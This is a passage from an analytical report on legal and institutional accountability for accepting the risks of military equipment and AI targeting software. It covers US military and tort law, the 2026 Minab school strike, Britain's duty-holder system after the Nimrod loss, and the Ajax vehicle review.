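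A charge becomes realistic when the signer skipped something the rules required. Suppose the colonel running the munition program knew that the software misidentified friendly vehicles 5 percent of the time in snow, and left this out of the assessment to keep the risk at Medium. That could support a charge of dereliction, and also one of making a false official statement if the colonel signed a document knowing it was false. Letting a unit fire the munition before anyone had accepted the risk could also be dereliction, but an honest choice between two defensible risk levels would not be.

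Service acquisition executives, who accept the gravest risks, are civilians, and military law covers civilians only in limited circumstances, such as when they accompany forces in the field. A civilian who accepted a risk carelessly could lose the job, but would probably not face a criminal charge without lying or taking a bribe. A general serving as a portfolio executive could face a court-martial for the same carelessness. Most offences under military law also have a five-year time limit, which runs from the offence, not the accident. If a general neglected to read a munition's test report in 2026 and the munition first killed someone in 2032, it would probably be too late to charge the general.

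There appears to be no public record of a court-martial over a signed risk acceptance.

### Claims against the government

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States when its employees' negligence injures them. But in *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the act does not cover injuries that service members suffer in the course of their service. The families of the two dead soldiers therefore cannot sue the Army, however careless its testing was. They receive survivors' benefits without having to prove fault, which is quicker and more certain than a lawsuit, but no judge examines the decision to field the munition.

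Civilians can sue under the act, but not over a discretionary decision, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Accepting a safety risk is almost certainly discretionary, because the official weighs safety against military need.

The exception does not apply when a rule leaves the official no choice. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that regulators had licensed it without first receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the regulators had no discretion to skip that step. By the same reasoning, a civilian injured by the munition near a training range in Texas might have a claim if the Army had fielded it without a mandatory test. If an official with the power to waive the test had done so first, the claim would probably fail, because the waiver would itself be a discretionary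 decision. The Barrier Removal Board's waivers could have this effect.

The act also excludes claims that arise from wartime combat and claims that arise in a foreign country. If a US strike kills a civilian abroad, the family may receive a voluntary payment but cannot use the act to demand compensation.

### The contractor defence

Because the government is hard to sue, injured people often sue the manufacturer instead. The U.S. Supreme Court set the main limit on these suits in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

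The Supreme Court agreed that contractors should have a defence, though it sent the case back for the appeals court to clarify its reasoning. A contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

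Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that the government is immune from suit over that choice. If juries could hold contractors liable for it, he argued, contractors would raise their prices and the government would pay anyway.

The third condition is there because, under the first two alone, a contractor that reported a danger might lose the contract, while one that hid it would risk nothing. Suppose the munition's vendor discovers the 5 percent error rate in snow. If it tells the Army and the Army approves the design anyway, the vendor has met the third condition and may escape liability when a soldier dies. If it hides the result, it loses the defence and a jury can hear the case.

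Disclosing a defect does not help the vendor if the munition fails the second condition. If the contract requires an error rate below 1 percent in all weather, a munition with a 5 percent rate in snow does not conform. The vendor would want the Army to change the specification in writing. A safety official can accept the hazard by signing for it, but that signature might not amend the contract. Some appeals courts, however, have treated the military's continued use of equipment with a known fault as approval of its design.

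The condition also covers only dangers the contractor knows about, so a vendor that never tests in snow has no failures in snow to disclose. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the defence would protect a contractor no matter how obvious the defect, "so long as the contractor missed it", and that approval might be no more than a rubber stamp. The criticism applies strongly to machine learning, where a vendor can usually find more failures by looking for them. The Army can reduce the problem by specifying in the contract which failures the vendor must look for.

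#### Why AI vendors may not qualify

The first condition is the hardest to meet for AI. In *Boyle*, Scalia gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open, so the defence would not apply. Adopting a commercial language model within 30 days of its public release, as the Pentagon does, seems very similar to buying stock equipment.

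A custom model may not qualify either. Scalia also described a contract for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build the unit. The maker could add a safety feature required by state law without breaking the contract, so state law would still apply. A contract that sets a detection rate but leaves the training data and model design to the vendor is similar. In 2010 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied the defence to an engineering company that worked on a project in New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina, because the specifications were not reasonably precise.

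Nobody can write down in advance how a network with millions of weights should respond to every image, which limits how far the government could help vendors qualify for the defence by specifying a model in more detail. The closest thing to approving such a specification would be a record showing that officials had seen the model's test failures, broken down by weather and target type, before they accepted it.

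#### Contractors in a war zone

A contractor that runs or updates software during a war may claim protection because its work is part of combat. In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed that argument in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Winston Hencely, a soldier, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries in 2016 when a Taliban operative employed by a subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor, the main contractor, had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required.

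Six justices held that state law could apply, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. Suppose the Army tells a vendor not to change a targeting model during an operation, but the vendor installs an update that causes the model to label friendly trucks as hostile. A soldier wounded as a result would now have a much better chance of suing. If the Army had ordered the update, the vendor could argue that the soldier was challenging a military decision.

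Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that such trials would draw in the military anyway. Fluor planned to blame the Army for letting the bomber onto the base, and might demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. That is a real drawback, but such trials are also one of the few ways a court might examine a decision to accept a risk, because a vendor facing large damages has every reason to show that the Army knew about the fault.

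The government can still withhold evidence as a state secret. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the crash of a B-29 bomber that was testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians aboard asked to see the Air Force's accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force keep it secret. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment.

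| Who suffers harm | Claim against the US government | Claim against the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier on duty | *Feres* bars it | Possible, unless the vendor meets *Boyle*'s conditions or the suit challenges a military decision |
| An American civilian near a training range | Possible if officials broke a mandatory rule, but not if they used discretion | Possible, with the same limits |
| A foreign civilian in a wartime strike abroad | The exceptions for combat and foreign countries bar it | Possible in principle, but very hard if a commander chose the target |

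### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Under such terms, a vendor cannot forbid a use the law allows. Even if a vendor says its model is not reliable enough to rank targets, the Pentagon may use it for that.

These terms probably move some of the legal risk to the government. The military alone decides how to use the model, so harm from an unwise use looks more like the result of the military's own decision, which *Hencely* suggests courts may still protect. In practice, the government is so rarely liable that the victims may bear much of the loss. The terms do not cure a defect in the model or excuse a vendor that hides one. A careful vendor would accept them and attach a plain list of what its model does badly. The list would help the vendor meet *Boyle*'s third condition and prevent officials from claiming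 later that they had not been told.

Vendors can also ask the Pentagon to indemnify them against unusually hazardous risks under Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to reconsider their risks and prices after *Hencely*, so more of them may ask for indemnity. Indemnity would ensure that victims who won in court were paid, but it would also weaken the vendor's incentive to find faults. The Pentagon could make indemnity conditional on the vendor disclosing its own test results.

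### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts reach at least 175. Most of the dead were children.

The Pentagon has not published any findings. In March, two US officials told The Intercept that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, which contradicted President Trump's account. A formal investigation followed, and investigators planned to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike, according to an unnamed official cited by Michigan Public (2026). The Pentagon gave the case to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say the general submitted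 a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. On 13 July members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Everything known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, outside investigators and the companies involved.

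#### What the accounts agree on

Most accounts attribute the deadly strike on a school in Iran to outdated information. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military base. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

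Three sources later told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's software for developing targets had displayed alerts about the old intelligence. If this is right, people overrode the software's warnings.

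AI's part in the strike is disputed. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. It added that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. In May, Klare (2026) wrote in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it was still unclear whether AI had played any part.

In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline overstates the evidence, because the officials named AI as one of four causes and the Pentagon has not endorsed the list. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target,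 according to EconoTimes.

#### What the companies have said

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, has said it is up to military customers to determine who makes which decision (*Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*, a summary of a BBC report).

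Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg, "We don't know exactly how these models were used". According to News Times (2026), he added that a human had made the final decision and that the use described did not break Anthropic's "red lines", the uses it forbids. A vendor that does not know how the military used its model cannot tell whether the model failed. Even if a person gave final approval, AI may have contributed to the decision by presenting the target to that person.

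These accounts are compatible. An old database may have listed the school as part of the base, Maven may have ranked it, and an officer may have approved it without looking at a recent photograph. The database could have misled planners even without AI. But if the software produced targets faster than people could recheck them, it would have made them less likely to catch an old error.

No public account shows that Maven had failed a relevant test or that an official had accepted the risk of outdated data. If testers never deliberately gave Maven outdated data, the deficiency was a missing test. The logs could show how long the officer had, how the alert appeared and who dismissed it.

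### Responsibility under the law of war

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. If the United States broke the law of war in Minab, it owes reparation whether the fault lay with an analyst, a commander or a program manager.

Compensation can be hard to collect from a state. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, partly under a 1955 treaty with the United States. The United States settled in 1996 and paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. It has since ended the treaty, so Iran would now find it harder to bring a case.

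Individual criminal responsibility requires more than a mistake. The law of war obliges attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, but an attacker who believes that a school is a barracks is not deliberately attacking civilians. Some international tribunals have accepted recklessness as enough for a war crime, while the US military generally looks for intent. The UN mission cited grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime and, according to heise online's *UN* (2026), also pointed to outdated target data. "Grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, but the case for recklessness would be stronger if investigators confirm that warnings were ignored.

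Commanders can be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. A prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Each part of this test makes it hard to convict an official who approved fielding:

- A portfolio executive has no command over the unit that fires the weapon.
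- If the crew made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for anyone above them to answer for.
- Knowing that software has a 5 percent error rate is not the same as knowing that soldiers are about to commit a crime.

A prosecutor would have a stronger case if officials had knowingly supplied a weapon that could not distinguish soldiers from civilians at all, because the law bans such weapons. Few test deficiencies are that severe. There is also no obvious court to hear the case, since neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, and US prosecutors would have to charge their own government's officials.

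If Autonomous Warfare Command ends up both buying drones and directing their use, one officer could accept a drone's faults and also command the people who fly it. That officer would be easier to hold responsible than a portfolio executive is today.

### Whether the nearest operator takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Operators are exposed to this blame because they act last and investigators can usually see their actions on a recording, while the official who accepted the fault may have changed jobs years earlier.

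The Patriot cases give the claim some support, because an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer in the command centre while nobody penalised the officials who had left known faults unfixed. But discipline can reach higher, as it did after a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people. The crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the list of protected sites, and some of the aircraft's systems then failed. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but charged none with a crime. In the Minab case, the leaked accounts put at least as much blame on analysts, officials who ignored warnings and those who cut staff as on the officer who approved the strike.

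Signatures and logs already identify who decided when the risk is a safety hazard that engineers have graded, and to that extent they answer Elish's argument. They are much less likely to do so for software that recommends targets, because a wrong target may not count as an accident, and perhaps nobody had to sign for the error rate.

The logs are also less reliable than the reply implies. Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error in a US strike on 2 February 2024. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used at any point in choosing the target, then said the command could not determine whether it had. A complete log would have answered the question, so either nobody kept one or nobody could find or read it.

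Even a good record is of little use if the organisation under investigation controls it. If Maven's logs show who dismissed an alert about the school, Central Command may have known that person's name since the spring. Someone outside the command should therefore hold a copy of the logs and risk acceptances for any system that helps choose targets.

### Reporting AI failures without punishment

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May draft would create a Pentagon-wide program for reporting AI incidents. Service members, civilian staff and contractors at any level could report a failure in good faith, and the department could not punish them or their companies solely for doing so. Safety boards make a similar promise to witnesses, but this protection would apply even if no one had died.

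Reports would be compulsory whenever an AI system caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits, badly degraded a mission, or behaved in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The last category covers near misses, which are far more common than deaths and so reveal faults sooner. It could cover a case in which software used old data to rank a school as a target, even if an officer rejected the target in time.

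One official would sort the reports by whether they needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, the program would have to write a plan to fix the fault, and the Pentagon would have to confirm that any promised fixes were in place before units could keep using the system. The program would need a way to get logs and model information to investigators quickly. Congress would receive yearly figures through 2031.

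The draft calls for "prompt" reports but sets no deadline, and it would let the Secretary choose an official who is also responsible for fielding AI quickly. A command might avoid reporting a strike like the one in Minab by attributing the harm to people or old data rather than the AI.

The draft also doesn't connect an incident to the decision that allowed it. Congress could require each report of a serious incident to include the system's test results and any risk acceptance or waiver that covered the fault. If there was none, the report should record that, so officials learn which risks their units were taking that no one had accepted.

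## Britain's named risk holders

In Britain, the officer who runs a dangerous military activity is personally accountable for the risk to life, and the officials who bought the equipment cannot accept that risk on the officer's behalf. The Ministry of Defence adopted this system after an air accident in which three organisations had shared the safety work and none had done it properly.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

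On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out who was responsible. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the inquiry also had to examine how safety cases were compiled in general. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

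*The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that escaping fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The duct and the refuelling equipment had been in the aircraft for decades, but BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod project team missed the danger when they wrote a safety case in the early 2000s. An extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

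BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved but let its customer believe the job was finished. The project team then closed many of them with little evidence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case became a paperwork exercise because of a widespread assumption that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

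Each organisation could point to another that should have caught the error. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, but also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation that had weakened the airworthiness system and put budgets ahead of safety. His 90 recommendations included shorter safety cases written in-house and clearly identified duty holders. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, announced a military aviation authority and changes to airworthiness management, as UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records.

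### What a duty holder must do

The Military Aviation Authority began work in 2010, and the Ministry of Defence later extended its system of duty holders to ships, land vehicles and other hazardous activities. The system usually has three levels. A delivery duty holder, such as an air base commander, runs the activity from day to day. An operating duty holder is a more senior officer responsible for several such units. The senior duty holder is normally the head of the service, who can take a risk directly to the Defence Secretary. All three can delegate tasks but not their accountability.

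The people who buy and maintain the equipment supply the evidence, and the duty holder decides whether it is good enough. In the United States, by contrast, acquisition officials accept the safety risk, and the users' representative has to concur only in the more serious cases.

A duty holder must show that the risk to life is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. For the first test, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's civilian safety regulator, suggests an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 a year on a worker's risk of being killed by the job, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The second test comes from a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, and requires an employer to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

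Suppose British soldiers train with the recognition munition from the earlier examples, and engineers expect its errors to kill two of them over ten years. A radio device that identifies friendly vehicles would prevent 1.5 of those deaths on average and cost £6 million. That is £4 million for each death prevented, about twice the value that British officials usually place on preventing a death. A cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate, so the Army should buy the device. If the device cost £600 million, the duty holder could reasonably do without it, provided the remaining risk was tolerable. A sufficiently senior US official could accept the risk without the device at either price.

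The same reasoning applies to a missing test. A duty holder who does not know how the munition's software behaves in snow cannot show that the risk there is tolerable. The duty holder can have someone run the test, or forbid firing in snow until someone has. If neither is possible, the duty holder must refer the risk upward or stop the activity.

A stop can be partial. When broken parts grounded about 6,000 Army trucks in late 2025, duty holders could still run them within strict limits during repairs, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament (Hansard, *Ajax Armoured Vehicle*, 2025). The RAF went further in April 2014, when it halted all air cadet gliding because it could not be sure that the gliders were airworthy, and many stayed grounded for years.

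A brigade under attack, unlike cadets waiting for a glider, may need its equipment at once. A duty holder who is personally accountable for an accident has the same incentive to refuse approval as a tester with a veto. Referring the risk to the Defence Secretary helps because a minister can weigh the risk of an accident against the danger of leaving troops without the equipment.

Personal accountability also has some legal force. Prosecutors can charge people who work for the ministry with workplace safety offences, but they cannot charge the ministry itself, because it is part of the Crown.

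### A regulator that can stop an activity

The aviation authority is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, which the ministry set up in 2015. Its regulators write safety rules and inspect units. They can order a unit to correct a failing, or prohibit an activity until the unit has dealt with the danger. The US test director has no such power over a fielded system and, once the required testing is complete, can only advise.

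The British regulators judge whether people are controlling a danger, not whether equipment would work in combat. They might have little reason to act on a chemical detector that is harmless to carry but useless in an attack. Britain also has no equivalent of section 4171, the US law that bars full production of major weapons until Congress receives an independent report.

The Defence Safety Authority's independence is also less secure than it looks. It rests on a charter from the Defence Secretary, while the US test director's independence rests on an act of Congress. A future Defence Secretary could narrow the authority's powers without asking Parliament.

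### Who is responsible for AI

Britain's main rules for military AI are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. The November 2024 version appears to be the latest. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* lists the five principles of JSP 936 as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

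Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with these principles, according to UK Defence Journal. The senior officer oversees AI across a whole organisation, while a duty holder answers for the risk to life in a particular activity. For the recognition munition, the senior officer would check whether its developers had followed the AI principles, and the duty holder would decide whether soldiers could fire it on a range.

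The principles also cover more kinds of harm. The ministry first set them out in a 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which counts civilians and the targets of military action among the people AI affects. The reliability principle covers mission failure because it requires a system to perform as its designers intended. If the chemical detector failed to sound during an attack, it would not meet that principle even if nobody died.

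However, a principle demands much less than a duty holder's two tests. Duty holding grew out of workplace safety law. It covers passers-by near a firing range as well as soldiers, but it does not fit the case of a family abroad whose house an officer approves as a target because software mislabelled it. British forces deal with that danger through the law of war, legal reviews of weapons and rules of engagement. No published rule appears to require a named person to show that the software's rate of wrong targets is as low as reasonably practicable.

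The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, so outsiders cannot check how the ministry grades harm to civilians. Even the public part is hard to apply. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews its requirements and examines the practical problems of implementing them. A requirement that a model be reliable does not specify how many trials to run or which errors matter most, and a senior officer who oversees dozens of systems is unlikely to work that out for each one.

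### The Ajax armoured vehicle

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the British Army. It is a good test of whether named risk holders learn about known faults in time, although it does not depend on AI.

The Army's Ajax vehicles were due in service in 2017. Soldiers in trials complained of noise and vibration, which led to the Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021). That review found failings in how officials had handled the complaints and in how the ministry buys equipment, according to the ministry's *The Ajax Lessons Learned Review*. A second inquiry, Sheldon's *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023), made 24 recommendations.

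Pollard (2026) told Parliament in *Ajax Vehicles* that the Ajax program had met every agreed criterion for initial operating capability, including safety, by 23 July 2025. This status means the Army can send a first squadron on operations.

Besides using the checklist, Pollard asked five senior people about the safety risk the day before announcing the milestone on 5 November 2025, according to Felstead (2026), in *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*. The minister asked the head and deputy head of the Army, the general in charge of the Field Army, the program's senior responsible owner, and the national armaments director, who oversees buying. The head of the Army, who was the right person to ask as the Army's senior duty holder, called Ajax "demonstrably safe", according to Forces News' *Head of the Army told me Ajax was safe to operate*.

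On 22 November, about 30 soldiers reported symptoms from noise and vibration during Exercise Titan Storm on Salisbury Plain. Pollard (2025) told Parliament that commanders stopped the exercise immediately and that nobody went to hospital. The count later rose to 35, including two soldiers whose symptoms were unrelated to Ajax. Pollard paused all trials after a second incident, which occurred during a trial at Bovington on 12 December (Parallel Parliament, *Ajax Programme Debate*, 2026).

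James Cartlidge, a former procurement minister, told Parliament of receiving similar assurances while in office, and said that both ministers had been misled.

#### Who knew what

A ministerial review reported in January 2026 that officials had accurately told ministers that Ajax was safe to operate. But their advice had left out the full combined extent of the known risks, especially vibration injuries and the program's history. *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026) quotes Pollard as saying that problems people had raised "were not being elevated to an appropriate level".

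Both findings can be true, because hazards that each pass a test individually can fail it when combined. Suppose a crew member faces ten separate hazards, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing death in a year. Each is well inside the civilian limit of 1 in 1,000, but together they come to about 1 in 500, double the limit. Ajax's known problems caused injuries rather than deaths, but the risks add up in the same way.

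Pollard withdrew Ajax's operational status, and the senior responsible owner left the post. Oversight of the program went to the national armaments director, who had also vouched for the vehicle's safety when only weeks into the job.

Pollard (2026) reported in April that Army investigators had found no single cause for the injuries, and that noise and vibration were below legal limits. The investigators pointed to incorrect track tension, loose or missing bolts on engine decks, cold, poor air inside the vehicles and differences in training. Ajax had also covered 42,000 km in testing without similar injuries, so the evidence does not simply point to an old vibration fault that the Army hid. A panel of 51 experts later agreed that the vehicle is safe when soldiers operate and maintain it correctly, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026).

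The vehicle was safe only with the right track tension and all its bolts, but the Army sent soldiers out in vehicles that did not meet those conditions. Ministers could therefore learn little about the 23 vehicles on the exercise from an assurance about the design.

Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's major projects authority, completed the most thorough inquiry on 30 November 2026. According to Felstead, Simcock found that when the ministry declared Ajax operational, its quality was "well short" of what a real deployment would have required. Design and build faults made the vehicles unreliable and hard to maintain. According to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026), Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers, and instead cited optimism bias, poor communication and failures to listen.

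Simcock also noted that Sheldon had found many of the same shortcomings in 2023. The program's leaders had all changed since then, so Simcock blamed its culture and systems more than individuals. This is a problem for a system that relies on naming individuals. The minister put the question to identifiable people who answered in writing, but their answer was wrong because the concerns had not reached them in full. Personal accountability may discourage subordinates from passing bad news to a superior who will have to answer for it, though the Ajax findings do not establish that this happened.

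The system worked better once soldiers fell ill. They reported their symptoms, commanders halted the exercise, and the minister stopped training within days. But among individuals, the head of the program faced the main public consequence, and no duty holder appears to have faced a published penalty.

In April, Pollard announced that separate named people in the Army chain of command would be responsible for operating Ajax and for maintaining it. This split, borrowed from aviation, is meant to stop a commander's wish to use a vehicle from overriding its maintenance. It directly addresses the loose bolts and track tension, but it will not help if the maintainer's objections go unheard, as earlier warnings did.

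An AI duty holder would have a harder job. Ajax made its own crews ill, and they noticed within eight days of starting the exercise. An officer using software that picks 5 percent of targets wrongly would have no such symptoms, and the people it harms cannot report to the officer's unit. Pollard asked the five leaders whether Ajax was safe, which was too easy to answer with a yes. Before declaring AI targeting software operational, a minister should ask for the hazards still open, the combined risk, the conditions nobody has tested and the names of any engineers or operators who disagree.
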